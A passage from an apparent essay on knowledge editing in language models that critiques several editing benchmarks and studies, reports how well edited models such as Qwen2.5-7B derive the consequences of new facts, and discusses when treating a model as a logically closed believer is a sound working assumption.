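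*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, June 2026) is weaker evidence of failed deductive closure than it might seem. The study used software to find general rules in a database of facts, then tested whether edited models followed them. It reports a gap of up to 24% between questions about the edited fact and questions about its consequences. But one of its rules is that spouses share a nationality, so an edit that makes the actress Valerie Hobson Australian implies that her husband is Australian too. Spouses often share a nationality, but they don't have to, so a model that leaves her husband's nationality unchanged has made no mistake. The models were also versions of GPT-2, which is very old. In one dataset, the medium-sized version gave exactly the right answer to only 7.6% of questions about the edited facts, so there was little edited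 knowledge whose consequences could be tested.

*CRANE* (2026) examines newer models that handle images and reason before they answer. Editing methods that store the new fact in an external memory and look it up by the wording of the input succeeded on the original question but failed on rephrased and multi-hop versions. Such a lookup changes one answer without changing anything the model could use to derive others.

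The newest evidence comes from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (November 2026), which traced the failure of edited facts to the form in which fine-tuning stores the bridge entity. It also tested CaKE, which edits a model by training it on practice questions that another language model writes for each new fact. On two-hop questions where the new fact supplies the bridge, CaKE scored 27% to 34%, about the same as the 30% for plain fine-tuning, so more reasoning practice did not help while the bridge was still stored in the wrong form.

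Correcting the form helped. For 81% of the questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer before the edit, it could answer the corresponding new question afterward, compared with 37% after plain fine-tuning.

An edit should also leave unchanged whatever doesn't follow from it, and even the best method did worse at this. Teaching a model one person's new citizenship, for example, can disturb what it says about other people's. Of the neighbouring facts that Qwen2.5-7B had known, it still gave 42% correctly after plain fine-tuning and 66% after the improved method. The improved method therefore brought the model closer to closure, but the model lost about a third of those facts in the process. Moreover, doing as well with new facts as with old ones is a weak standard, since the unedited model often failed to combine its original facts.

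### When closure is a usable assumption

Closure can be a good working assumption when the relevant facts are in the prompt, the chain of look-ups is short and the model is strong. Someone who gives a current model two short tables and asks for an entry that requires both can expect the right answer. Closure is also a reasonable assumption for well-known stored facts if the model is allowed to reason in writing and the question names the first item in the chain. The model then uses a few extra tokens and gets the combined question wrong only slightly more often than the separate questions.

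Treating a model as a logically closed believer works poorly for immediate answers, where success varies with the kind of bridge entity and a user can't easily tell which kind a question has. It also works poorly for questions that name an obscure item and ask for what people usually identify it by, such as the composer of a little-known work, unless there are few possible answers. After a model is edited or fine-tuned, anyone who depends on a consequence of the new fact should test that consequence, along with some facts that ought to have stayed the same.

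The assumption is most misleading when people use it to infer from a wrong answer that a model lacks a fact. A closed believer that lacks a conclusion must lack at least one of the premises, so a tester might decide that a model is missing an underlying fact because it fails a question that combines facts or reverses one. When GPT-4 failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, such a tester would have wrongly concluded that it didn't know who Tom Cruise's mother was. To find out whether a model has stored a fact, a tester has to ask about it in the direction the training text is likely to have stated it, and in more than one wording.
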